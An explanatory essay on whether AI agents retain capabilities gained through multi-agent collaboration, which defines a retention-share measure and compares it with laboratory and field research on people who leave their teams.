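# Whether AI agents keep the capabilities they gain by working together

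## What it would mean to keep a capability after a collaboration

An AI agent is a language model given instructions, tools and a working record so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Several agents that exchange messages or share work on a task form a multi-agent system, which can sometimes solve problems that none of its members can solve alone. Researchers have often measured this advantage, but they have seldom tested what a member can do after the collaboration ends.

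Suppose three agents repair faulty programs as a team. One reads the error logs and proposes causes, another writes patches, and a third runs the tests and sends bad patches back. Together they fix a program that none of them could fix alone. The operator then shuts down the team and starts the patch-writer alone on a different program with a similar fault. It may do better or worse than it did before joining the team, or the same. That depends mostly on where the team's ability was located, and much of it may never have been in the patch-writer.

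A capability gained in a collaboration can be held in an agent's weights, its context or its external memory. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and only training or direct editing changes them. Context is the text the model can see while it works, such as its instructions, its partners' messages and the files it has opened. It disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. External memory consists of the notes, code, databases and skill files (written procedures for a kind of task) that agents save and can read in later sessions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) makes the same distinctions and attributes common confusions about what chatbots remember to people mixing up the three.

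### Why an agent can leave with nothing

A person who spends a day working with two colleagues goes home with a changed brain, whether or not anybody took notes. A language model in ordinary use does not change in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function: a prompt goes in, an answer comes out, and nothing inside carries over to the next call. Put a little more formally, the agent draws its answer from a distribution

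$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}, \text{weights}).$$

If a collaboration leaves an agent's weights unchanged and the operator erases every message and file, the agent starts a new task with the same weights and context as it would have before the collaboration, so the distribution of its answers is also the same. Its solo score (its result on a test it takes alone) can still vary, because models pick their words partly at random, but the expected score cannot change. If the operator had copied the patch-writer before the project, no test could distinguish the copy from the agent that took part.

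"Every message and file" includes records of the team's work that nobody calls memory, such as a patched program left on the disk. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that keep drafts, terminal state and half-finished files outside the prompt so that they can resume after an interruption. Lin adds that companies may reuse logs for later training, in which case the collaboration would affect the weights of a later version of the model.

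### Five places where a team's gain can sit

A capability that a team of agents gains can depend on an agent's weights, its context, external memory, its partners, or the rules for how they interact. When the collaboration ends, some of these are lost and others remain, depending on whether the operator closes sessions, deletes files or retrains models.

A single agent can take its weights, context and external memory with it when a collaboration ends. The weights hold a gain only if somebody trains the model on the team's work. The context holds it only while the session stays open, so a patch-writer that has just read its partner's diagnosis can apply it to the next program in that session. A skill file lasts longer. The patch-writer can write down instructions to reproduce the failure first and keep the change small, then read them at the start of tomorrow's session. *What Improves, Who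 Drives It* (2026) makes the general point that software agents improve on later tasks only if something is retained from earlier ones, whether rules, recorded experience, changes to the surrounding software or learned parameters.

In the simplest case, a gain depends on an agent's partners because they have information it lacks. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams fairly with single agents, gives an extreme example. Each of three agents sees one of three independent fair coin flips, and the task is to say whether the number of heads is odd. All three flips together determine the answer, but any two leave the odds at fifty-fifty, so an agent tested alone can only guess, however well the team did.

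Training can also make a gain depend on an agent's partners. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), two jointly trained agents reached 96% accuracy on a planning task, but only 6% when their roles were swapped. Training had changed the weights of both agents, but what they had learned was nearly useless outside the arrangement they had trained in.

The rules of interaction are the most easily overlooked source of a team's capability. If three agents answer a question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time (a 34.3% chance that all three are right plus a 44.1% chance that exactly two are). The team is more than eight percentage points more accurate than its members, although no agent has learned anything. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that most of the apparent benefit of debate between models comes from voting in this way. In its theoretical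 model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Discussion changes individual beliefs without improving them on average, and the gain comes from the final vote. If so, the agents gain no capability from the debate that they could keep after the team breaks up.

Some rules are more elaborate than a vote. *EvoTeam* (2026) stores reusable teams together with rules for handing work from one agent to the next, and removing both lowered the score in all six benchmark settings. (Removing the handoff rules alone raised it slightly in one of them, from 65.65 to 66.40, so written rules can also get in the way.)

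Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (released in September 2026 and dated 2027), divide an agent differently, into a model, a stock of reusable artifacts such as memories, skills and tools, and a harness. The harness is the running logic that assembles the context, calls tools, determines when to retry and coordinates models. They classify each component by its role in later work, whatever its file format. A small set of extra weights in a separate file is part of the model, a script that the agent can call is an artifact, and the logic that determines when to call it is part of the harness.

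Weights and external memory fit the first two headings directly. The rules of interaction count as harness. From the team's point of view, the partners do too, because the survey represents a team's harness as a graph of agents and the links between them, with roles, a schedule and a rule for combining answers. Context has no heading because it does not last. By the survey's definition, a collaboration transfers nothing if its effects end with the episode.

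This bookkeeping matters because the same good behaviour can come from different components. If the patch-writer, now alone, tries a patch, sees a test fail and rolls the change back, training may have taught the model to do that, a skill file may recommend it, or the harness may force a rollback after every failed test. Luo and colleagues propose restoring one changed component at a time to its old version and running the same tasks again; the drop in score is that component's contribution. If two components have changed, all four combinations of old and new need testing, since a new skill file may be useless without the new rule for opening it.

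### The retention share

How much a member keeps can be written as a fraction of what the team had to offer:

$$\text{retention share} = \frac{\text{solo score after} - \text{solo score before}}{\text{team score} - \text{solo score before}}$$

Before it joined the team, the patch-writer repaired 40 of 100 test programs. The team repaired 80. Working alone again on programs of the same difficulty, the patch-writer repaired 60. It kept 20 points of the team's 40-point advantage, or one half.

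Subtracting the starting score changes results a great deal. Aluru, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *SMAGDi*, trained a pair of small models on debates among five larger ones and reported that the pair retained 88% of the team's accuracy, which is the pair's score divided by the team's. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the pair scored 74.6 and the team 84.2. But a small model fine-tuned on the benchmark without the debates scored 67.9, which is already 81% of the team's score. Measured from that baseline, the pair closed 6.7 points of a 16.3-point gap, or 41%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it closed 3.7 points of 14.0, or 26%.

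### When the share misleads

Even with the starting score subtracted, the share combines three questions that need separate answers: whether the team gained anything, whether the member kept what the team gained, and whether the member would have learned it alone.

Some teams gain almost nothing from collaboration that their members could keep. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), refining a single agent's prompt raised its success rate by 0.097 over the stock version, while a full team of planner, executor and critic gained 0.112. The difference of 0.015 is not statistically significant (p = 0.80). It is also so small that, if the retention share were calculated by dividing by it, an error of one percentage point in the member's later score would shift the share by two thirds.

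The denominator can also be negative. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of models group exercises from organisational psychology, and the teams did substantially worse than their own expert member, even when the prompts named the expert and urged the others to defer. The formula gives misleading results for such an expert. If it scored 80 alone, 70 in the team and 75 alone afterwards, its share is −5 divided by −10, again one half, even though its solo score fell. Luo and colleagues consider such a ratio informative only when the denominator is positive and large enough to keep the ratio stable, and they want the raw scores reported as well.

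Computation is a more awkward problem because it can raise a team's score without any real collaboration. Five agents talking for two rounds make about ten model calls where a lone agent makes one, and extra calls help a lone agent too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked results from *Debate or Vote* on 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 0.670, debate among five agents averaged 0.715, and a majority vote over five answers, with no communication, averaged 0.747. If a debater were later tested alone but allowed to answer five times and take the majority answer, its retention share would come out at about 1.7 even if it had learned nothing from the debate.

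The remedy is to give the agent the same budget in both solo tests, and to compare the team with a single agent that has the same budget as the whole team. Many team advantages then disappear. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single pass and a repeated-sampling baseline was also available. In 53 of them, the team's advantage vanished or reversed against that baseline. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning text, and single agents matched or beat teams in three model families.

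Teams can gain from communication when agents hold different evidence, as with the coin flips, because messages can give an agent information it could not get by reasoning alone. If every agent reads the same material, their messages cannot add information to it, and discussion is just one way of using computation.

Even if the team's advantage is real, the member's share can fall below 0, which means that it now does worse alone than it did at the start. Saved records could cause this. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), single agents revised their own notes and tools between rounds of games, with frozen weights and a fresh context for each game. In the dungeon game NetHack, the mean score of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to about 420 over the run. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until an error in a tool it had made caused its results to drop sharply.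 These agents worked alone, but a bad file inherited from a team could plausibly do the same harm. A share above 1 means that the member now does better alone than the old team did. The member may have kept learning, the team may have been holding it back, or the second test may have been easier.

The choice of test also matters, because a patch-writer that has stored the team's fix for one program will do perfectly on that program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes retaining an update from showing that it improves later decisions, and showing improvement requires held-out tasks, which were not used in the learning.

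A solo test also misses skills that an agent uses only when working with others. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, estimated what each model contributed to a group by removing it and recording how far the group's score fell. In 12 of 15 combinations of model pool and type of collaboration, that contribution had no significant relation to the model's solo score. So an agent could become much better at critiquing other agents' work through teamwork and still have a retention share of zero. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) runs every task both alone and in a team, and scores a model as a teammate only on tasks that it can solve alone. A retention study would also need to test the model alone again after the teamwork.

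To test whether the member would have learned the same thing alone, we need a matched control, which is an agent that gets the same amount of training or practice by itself. Suppose a copy of the patch-writer practises alone on as many programs and rises from 40 to 55. The retention share is still one half, but only 5 of the 20 points the member gained are then due to the team. Those 5 points are an eighth of the team's advantage.

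Gains from solitary practice can be large. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5 went from 37.5% to 73.3% in the harder of two chess settings while working alone. Agents also tend to find the same things. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs experiments to improve the training of a small language model. When the researchers cut all contact between six of the agents, five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, which was to halve the batch size (how much data the model processes per training step). An agent that left the full team with that trick in its notes would have a positive retention share, even though it would probably have found the trick alone.

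*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained as a team with a control, the same model trained alone. One model solved 25.9% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 49.9% after training alone. A team made from that model, with three voters and an aggregator that settles the final answer, reached 50.9% after joint training, in which the weights change on tasks that the agents attempt together. The voters' own answers were less accurate than those of the model trained alone.

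Another team in that experiment did clearly better, at 57.6%. It paired a generator with an evaluator that sent unfinished answers back for another turn. The generator had learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and to complete the others on a later turn. This strategy helps only when the generator works with something that sends unfinished answers back.

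## Laboratory experiments on people who worked in groups and then alone

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested people alone after group work, usually comparing them with a control group that worked alone throughout. They call an improvement in a person's own performance group-to-individual transfer if it comes from the group and exceeds what practising alone would have produced. *How Much Group is Necessary* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) distinguishes this from learning to collaborate, such as finding out which colleague is good at what. People can use better task skills anywhere, whereas knowing how to work with two particular colleagues is of little use without them.

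Results from people help to identify which kinds of gain can pass from a group to an individual, but we cannot use them to estimate how much an AI agent would keep.

### Breaking a code

*Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer* (Laughlin, Carey and Kerr, 2008) has the clearest design for answering that question. The researchers gave sets of three people four code-breaking puzzles known as letters-to-numbers problems. In each puzzle, a random code matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9, and the solver tries to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and receives the answer in letters, such as DG. The solver then guesses what letters stand for and learns whether the guess is right.

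Some sums are much more informative than others. If A + B = DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to 17 at most. Adding all ten letters is more informative still, because the digits from 0 to 9 sum to 45, so the answer shows which letters stand for 4 and 5. A person who learns this trick from a partner can use it alone on the next puzzle, even though the code has changed.

Groups are good at these puzzles. In an earlier experiment, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four or five people proposed more complex equations than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and needed fewer trials. This is a demanding comparison, because three people working separately have three chances to do well. (Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups did.)

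Laughlin and colleagues then varied how many of four puzzles people solved in a group before working alone. The five sequences were GGGG, GGGI, GGII, GIII and IIII, where G is a puzzle solved as a group and I is one solved individually. People in the GIII and IIII sequences both worked alone on the second puzzle, but those in GIII had solved the first in a group. Both had practised on one puzzle, so IIII is a matched control, and any advantage for GIII must come from the group. People in the other three sequences were still working in groups on the second puzzle, and their results provide the team score.

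People who had worked in a group later did better alone than people who had always worked alone, even after only one group puzzle. On the second and third puzzles, they did as well alone as the groups did, so by the retention share they kept the group's full advantage.

On the fourth puzzle, people who had moved from group to individual work fell short of the groups. Laughlin and colleagues attributed this to exceptional performance in the GGGG sequence, in which groups stayed together for all four puzzles. The share of the group advantage that individuals kept dropped because the group score rose. Perhaps a group that stays together that long develops more than a strategy, such as a smooth way of dividing up the checking, which a person working alone cannot match. The high score may also be luck. Three of the five sequences were still working as groups on the second puzzle and two on the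 third, but only GGGG was on the fourth, so the benchmark depended entirely on how good those particular groups were.

Code-breaking also favours transfer, because a good idea is easy to prove. Anyone who hears about the 45 trick can add up the digits and see that it works. Stern and colleagues call this demonstrability, which requires the member with the right answer to have the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is right. They point out that earlier experiments found transfer on mathematical problems and on working out hidden rules, where demonstrability is probably also high. It is much harder to prove that an estimate of a city's population is right.

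### Estimating distances and weights

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, looked for transfer on this less promising kind of task. Participants estimated distances between European capitals, first alone for practice and then alternating between working alone and as a group. Their individual estimates became much more accurate after the first discussion and stayed about as accurate from then on. The weaker members improved, while the accuracy of each group's best member did not change.

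Schultze and colleagues also found that groups' joint estimates were no more accurate than the unweighted average of the individual estimates their members had made just beforehand. Researchers had usually explained the accuracy of groups by saying that they give more weight to their best members. In this experiment, the discussion had instead improved the members' own estimates.

But those participants kept returning to their groups, so the experiment could not show whether the improvement would last after the groups split up. Stern and colleagues tested this by splitting up some groups. They had 183 students estimate ten distances alone and then ten more under one of three conditions. Some students discussed every distance in groups of three. Others discussed only the first distance and then sat at separate tables for the remaining nine. Students in the control condition never talked.

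Before any discussion, members of the groups that would split up after one discussion had an average error of 48.0%. Their error was 29.7% on the first estimate after the discussion and 32.1% over the last eight estimates, and the difference between the two was not significant. Members of the groups that went on to hold ten discussions improved about as much, from 48.6% to 26.3% and then 29.7%. The controls barely improved.

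It is possible to work out a retention share from these figures. The groups that stayed together had an average error of 26.0% in their joint estimates. A person who left after one discussion therefore kept 15.9 points of a 22.0-point advantage, or 72%. (Subtracting the controls' small improvement of 1.8 points brings this down to 64%.)

The separated members did worse than the groups mostly because they had no one else's estimates to average with their own. When Stern and colleagues averaged the estimates of three former members of a group, the error was 25.5%, about the same as for groups that were still talking. That figure includes the one estimate the members had made together. Averaging the estimates of three people who had never met as a group gave an error of 32.1%, almost exactly that of one person working alone after a single discussion. So members kept part of the group's advantage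 when they worked alone, but lost the part that came from averaging several people's estimates.

The students learned very little geography from the discussion. Stern and colleagues split their errors into two kinds. Metric error is a wrong sense of scale, measured by how far a person's median estimate lies from the true median. Mapping error is putting the distances in the wrong order, such as thinking that London is closer to Rome than to Paris. Discussion reduced metric error by 15 points in the groups that split up and by 24 in those that stayed together, but had no significant effect on mapping error.

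People probably became more accurate because they traded reference values. Someone who hears that Germany is about 900 kilometres from north to south will not make wild guesses about the distance from London to Rome. An older experiment on car prices, by Sniezek and Henry, fits this explanation. Groups could discuss anything except numbers, and their members did not become more accurate afterwards.

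In a second experiment, 252 students estimated the weights of objects in the room, such as a hammer and an umbrella, without touching them. People are very bad at this and nearly always guess too high. Among members of the groups that split up, the error fell from 229% to 180% after their one discussion and stayed at 180% for the last eight objects, so the improvement again showed no sign of fading.

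However, the averages hide large differences between members. The table ranks members by their performance in the practice phase and gives the change in each member's error in percentage points. Positive numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Condition | Best member | Middle member | Weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, one discussion | 2.6 | 12.4 | 33.4 |
| Distances, discussion every time | −0.4 | 11.4 | 46.9 |
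| Distances, no discussion | −4.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Weights, one discussion | −58.7 | 45.9 | 160.3 |
| Weights, discussion every time | −29.0 | 83.8 | 207.2 |
| Weights, no discussion | −11.9 | −33.2 | 46.3 |

Some of this is regression to the mean. A person who came last in the practice phase was probably a little unlucky as well as unskilled, and tends to do better next time without any help. The weakest controls in the weights experiment improved by 46 points this way. The weakest members of real groups improved by three or four times as much, so most of their gain seems to come from the discussion.

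The best members gained nothing from working in a group, and they got worse at guessing the weights. After one discussion their error rose by 59 points, a statistically significant change, compared with 12 points for the best controls. This is negative transfer, in which a person performs worse alone because of time spent in the group. Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the rise, but the discussion could plausibly have contributed too. If everybody guesses too high, the best member is usually the one who guesses lowest, and listening to the others pulls that member's guesses up.

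The weights experiment also showed a gain that depended on working as a group. Here the joint estimates did beat the average of the members' own estimates, with an error of 134% against 144%, so the groups must have been relying more on their better members. They could do this only while those members were present. Stern and colleagues suggest that relying on better members helps when errors do not cancel out. Members' guesses fell on both sides of the truth 63% of the time in the distances experiment, where a plain average worked well, but only 33% of the time in the weights experiment.

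The individual gains were "stable" for about ten to fifteen minutes, the time students took to make ten estimates in the practice phase. A larger study by Cooper and colleagues (2008), summarised by Faculty Focus, analysed more than 100,000 attempts at a problem by 713 students and concluded that they kept their improvements after the group work ended. It also found that students of middling ability improved when paired with weaker ones, which suggests that people can learn without a more able partner, perhaps because having to explain a problem is useful in itself.

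### Remembering together

In experiments on memory, groups do poorly but their members still benefit. People typically study a list of items alone and later try to recall it, either together or separately. The fair comparison for a group of four is the combined recall of four people working separately, counting each item only once. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Hazards of Teamwork*, groups recall about 55% of the material, while the same number of people working separately recall almost 70% between them. Psychologists call this difference collaborative inhibition.

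One explanation for the inhibition is laziness, since people try less hard when others share the job. The psychologist Suparna Rajaram, whose review the article describes, doubts that this is enough. Everyone organises a list in memory in their own way, and hearing a partner call out items in a different order disrupts that organisation. Laziness alone would not explain why the inhibition disappears when experimenters supply memory cues, which make recall depend less on a private order.

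The effect on members' recall once they are alone again is less obvious. Rajaram lists ways the group session could hurt or help. Members may remain unable to recall items they failed to recall in the group, and they can absorb their partners' mistakes. But they also hear items they had forgotten, and their partners correct some of their errors.

Marion and Thorley (2016) pooled the experiments in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory* and found that, overall, collaborating improved later individual recall. Marion attributes the benefit to people being re-exposed to things they might otherwise have forgotten, and suggests that students who revise together will remember more individually (*Group work can harm memory*, Medical Xpress, 2016).

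Reporting the share of a group's advantage that its members retain would be misleading here, because whether the group has an advantage depends on the comparison. A group nearly always recalls more than any one member could, but it recalls less than the same number of people working separately with their answers pooled, and in that comparison there is no advantage to retain. Members still benefit from the group work whichever comparison is used, so a team can teach its members something even when it gets less done than they would have separately.

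They also gain something narrower than people did in the code-breaking experiment. Being reminded of a forgotten word helps people recall that word, but there is no reason to think it would help them memorise a new list. Laughlin and colleagues, by contrast, tested former group members on new codes.

### Who knows what

In all these experiments, the members of a group had the same job. Most working teams divide up both the job and the knowledge it requires. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, describe a transactive memory system as a shared division of the mental work of learning, storing, recalling and communicating information. Psychologists first studied it in couples. One partner might keep track of the bills and the other of the birthdays, so each only has to remember whom to ask about the rest.

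Researchers often shorten this to a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon think the short version leaves out too much. The members must actually know different things, since knowing who knows what is no use if everyone has the same knowledge. They also need ways to get new information to the right person and retrieve it when the task requires it. The system also keeps changing, because each exchange updates members' understanding of who is responsible for what.

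In a transactive memory system, each member can specialise more deeply in one part of a task and rely on the others for the rest, so members' knowledge becomes less alike over time. A member who leaves might then know more about one part of the job, and less about the whole, than somebody who had learned it alone. Almost the opposite happened in the estimation experiments, where discussion made members more alike as the weaker ones moved towards the best.

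*Group versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) reports the best-known experiment. Liang and colleagues trained people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everybody had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group kept the same partners, and people who had trained individually were put in new groups. Those who had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. From videotapes of the sessions, Liang and colleagues concluded that the main reason was transactive memory.

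The experiment didn't test what each person kept, because nobody built a radio alone at the end and no group-trained person built one with new partners. Training together might have taught each member more about radios, as well as teaching the group how to divide the work. The videotapes suggest that the groups learned to divide the work, but they don't rule out that members were also better individually. Testing group-trained people alone or with new partners would have helped to separate the two effects.

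A later experiment comes closer, because it changed the partners. Lewis and Herndon report that Lewis and colleagues (2007) let groups develop a transactive memory system on an assembly task, then replaced one member of each group. The groups kept using a division of knowledge that no longer matched their members, and their performance suffered. For example, if the member who left knew the wiring, the other two might keep asking the replacement about it, even though the replacement knows about something else. An arrangement that used to save time would then cause mistakes. The researchers attributed the poor results more to errors in how members exchanged knowledge than to gaps in what they knew.

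Coaching such groups to stop and reflect on what their members knew reversed the damage, and the coached groups did better than groups whose membership had never changed. The remaining members evidently still had useful knowledge but needed to work out again how it fitted together.

*Stronger-MAS* found the same kind of dependence in two jointly trained agents, which became nearly useless when they swapped roles. The people in the experiments recovered after pausing to think, but the agents' learned behavior was stored in their weights, and it is not clear that coaching would have been enough to change it.

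Transactive memory can also help a group with tasks that are new to it. Lewis, Lange and Gillis (2005), in *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer*, found that groups with an existing transactive memory system and experience of two tasks in the same field were more likely to develop an abstract understanding of that field. Lewis and Herndon describe one way this could happen, in which members notice links between the different things they know and so produce knowledge that none of them had before. They add that this knowledge helped the groups apply earlier learning to different tasks.

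A person could keep an abstract principle after leaving a group. But the experiment established only that groups improved, not how much of that improvement any member would have shown alone.

### What could pass to an individual

The gains that people were shown to keep, such as a strategy for choosing sums or knowledge of the length of Germany, could be explained in one conversation and used without a partner. People can pass such things on quickly, which would explain why one group session did as much as several. They would also be easy for an AI agent to keep if something saves them, because each fits into a line or two of notes.

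Averaging several estimates, giving more weight to the best member and knowing whom to ask (transactive memory) all need other people. The evidence that these gains did not carry over to working alone is weaker. It is fairly direct in the estimation experiments, where the same people gave both solo and joint answers. For transactive memory, it is inferred from how groups performed when people's partners changed. The transactive memory experiments described here scored only groups, not former members working alone.

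The estimation experiments give another reason for caution in applying this to AI. Members learned because someone else in the group knew better, and the person who knew best learned nothing. If three copies of one model are given the same material, none of them knows better than the others. If agents resemble people in this respect, the copies would learn little from each other unless one had happened to find a trick the others had missed.

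The experiments are also small in scale. In both of Stern and colleagues' experiments, the participants were students in their early twenties who worked in groups for between one and ten estimates. Liang and colleagues waited a week, the longest delay reported for any of these laboratory tasks. People who have spent years in a team have had far more time to learn from their colleagues and to come to depend on them, and the evidence on them comes from their careers after the team breaks up.

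## Field studies of people who left or lost their teams

Careers last far longer than laboratory experiments, but researchers cannot assign people to careers at random. Surgeons, analysts and scientists choose whom they work with and when to leave. Afterwards they usually join another team or carry on with whoever is left, whereas the students at Stern and colleagues' separate tables were alone. The field studies can therefore show how far a person's performance depends on particular colleagues and a particular workplace, but they cannot supply a retention share.

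### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

A heart surgeon who operates at two hospitals may work with two different teams in the same week. In Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s, about 30% of heart surgeons split their time this way in an average quarter. Most were contractors, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians were employees of one hospital and stayed there.

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used this arrangement to test whether practice at one hospital helps a surgeon at another. The paper was published in 2006 as *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*. Their data covered every coronary bypass operation in the state over two years, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. They measured whether each patient died in hospital, adjusting for how ill the patient had been beforehand.

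Surgeons who operate more often tend to lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano compared surgeons' patient death rates at each hospital with the number of operations they had done there and elsewhere in the previous quarter. About 18 more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, from a typical risk of 1.8%. An increase of one standard deviation at other hospitals went with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If practice improved only the surgeon's own hands and judgement, an operation should count the same wherever it took place.

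The evidence is in the average over thousands of patients, and individual records can look more dramatic than they are. One surgeon had a death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 6.8% at another, and the second rate was still five times the first after adjusting for how sick the patients were. But Huckman and Pisano chose that surgeon for the contrast, and the raw rates come from one death in 143 operations and five in 74, so luck could explain much of the difference.

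The result does not mean that surgeons leave their skill behind when they cross town. It concerns the benefit of recent practice, on top of whatever ability the surgeon already had. In most versions of the analysis, a surgeon's overall death rate in one quarter predicted deaths in the next, as we would expect if general skill travels with the surgeon. (That link disappeared when Huckman and Pisano gave each hospital its own fixed baseline, so it is not very secure.)

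The main alternative explanation is that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may have the influence to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists, and would then get better results there without having learned anything about working with them. Huckman and Pisano used the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of this influence. When they controlled for it, the benefit of same-hospital practice shrank by about a fifth but remained significant. The difference between the effects of same-hospital and other-hospital practice was no longer significant (p = 0.13).

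The researchers also could not tell whether surgeons and staff had learned to work together or had suited each other from the first day. The collaboration produced a new ability only if they had learned to work together, and even then, the ability seems to have been of little use with a different team.

### Analysts who change banks

Unlike the surgeons, who kept both their teams, stock analysts who change banks leave a team behind. Their later performance is easy to track because the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks analysts every year by polling the money managers who use their research. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 analysts who made the rankings between 1988 and 1996, at 78 American investment banks. When these analysts changed employers, they usually stayed in New York and covered the same industry for the same clients,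 so the bank was the main thing that changed. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

The performance of star analysts who moved dropped by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The drop was largest for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with stars who had stayed. Those who moved to a bigger bank often had no drop, but they did no better than before.

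*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) also found that the decline was especially pronounced among analysts who moved alone. Analysts who brought team members had no significant decline, either at first or later. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria about spending three days trying to get information from a company, a task that would have taken an assistant at Merrill less than an hour.

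This is good evidence that a star's results depend on more than the star, but it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from losing the old team, because analysts choose whether to move. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007), in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, found that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm and more likely to start their own, so the stars who did change banks were an unusual group. Some may have moved at their peak, just before a decline that would have come anyway. Comparing them with stars who stayed corrects for the tendency of top-ranked people to slip, but not for the possibility that movers chose their timing well.

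Moving with colleagues is also a choice. A bank that agrees to hire an analyst's whole team presumably expects that analyst to perform well, and this expectation is often correct.

The rankings also partly reflect the bank. Money managers score analysts on their forecasts, but also on accessibility and quality of service, and a good sales force helps with both of these. Groysberg and colleagues also describe managers who resented a new star's pay and withheld information. An analyst might therefore do worse because the new team is hostile, even if losing the old one did no harm. Bringing colleagues along would help whether the problem was the loss of the old team or the hostility of the new one.

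### Scientists and inventors whose partners die

Two inventors who stop working together usually have a reason. If they had run out of ideas, they might have produced fewer patents even if they had stayed together. Or one of them may have left for a better job, which may hide the damage done by the separation. Comparing people before and after they part therefore mixes the effect of losing a partner with the effect of whatever made them part.

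An unexpected death largely removes this problem, because it ends good and bad partnerships alike at a time that neither partner chose. It does not remove the need for a control group, since people's output rises and falls over a career whether or not anybody dies. Researchers therefore compare survivors with similar people whose partners lived:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{survivors}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{controls}}$$

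In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang applied this method to the life sciences. Among 10,349 eminent American scientists, they identified 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. They read obituaries and excluded 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death. The remaining 112 had 5,267 co-authors on medical school faculties. For 96% of these co-authors, Azoulay and colleagues found a control, a scientist with a similar career and publication record who had worked with an eminent scientist who did not die.

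After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the controls, weighting each paper by how often articles in its journal are cited. Some decline was expected, because joint papers with the star would soon stop. But output also fell, by a smaller amount, when Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star.

The timing is odd for a loss of skill. The decline grew gradually, became statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and showed no sign of reversing. Most of these people were also not working with the star at the time, and their last joint paper was on average more than nine years old. Those who had worked with the star most often or most recently did not decline significantly more than the others. The closest collaborators may have published slightly more independent work than before, perhaps because they found new partners.

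Azoulay and colleagues think that the co-authors lost a source of ideas. Those whose research was closest in subject to the star's had the sharpest declines, while the star's connections to the committees that award grants made no detectable difference. In their view, the co-authors kept what they had learned but stopped receiving new ideas, and took a few years to use up the star's last insights. Grief explains the decline less well, since its effect should be greatest at the start. The account is plausible, but several of the comparisons behind it are too imprecise to rule out the alternatives. The estimated effect of 8.2% may also be too low, because co-authors of eminent scientists make up 65% of the profession and some of the controls may have felt the loss too.

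Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American patent and tax records to study partnerships more typical than those with stars. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

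Eight years after the inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4% less than the controls, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor did not have similar losses, so disruption of the firm does not seem to explain them. Unlike among the scientists, closeness mattered here, and the survivors who had worked intensively with the dead inventor lost the most.

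When Jaravel and colleagues left out patents that the survivor had invented jointly with the dead partner, the effect became much smaller, although the survivors' other patents also suffered. Most of the loss was therefore in joint work. The researchers attribute the value of these partnerships mainly to experience, because two inventors become more productive together over several projects. They reject the explanation that some pairs are simply a good match from the start. The data on surgeons could not show which explanation was right.

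The main weakness is that the tax records did not give the cause of death. An inventor who dies at 58 may have been ill for years, and the partnership may have been failing long before the death. Jaravel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without people who had ever claimed large medical deductions. They also found that survivors and controls followed similar trends in the years before the death.

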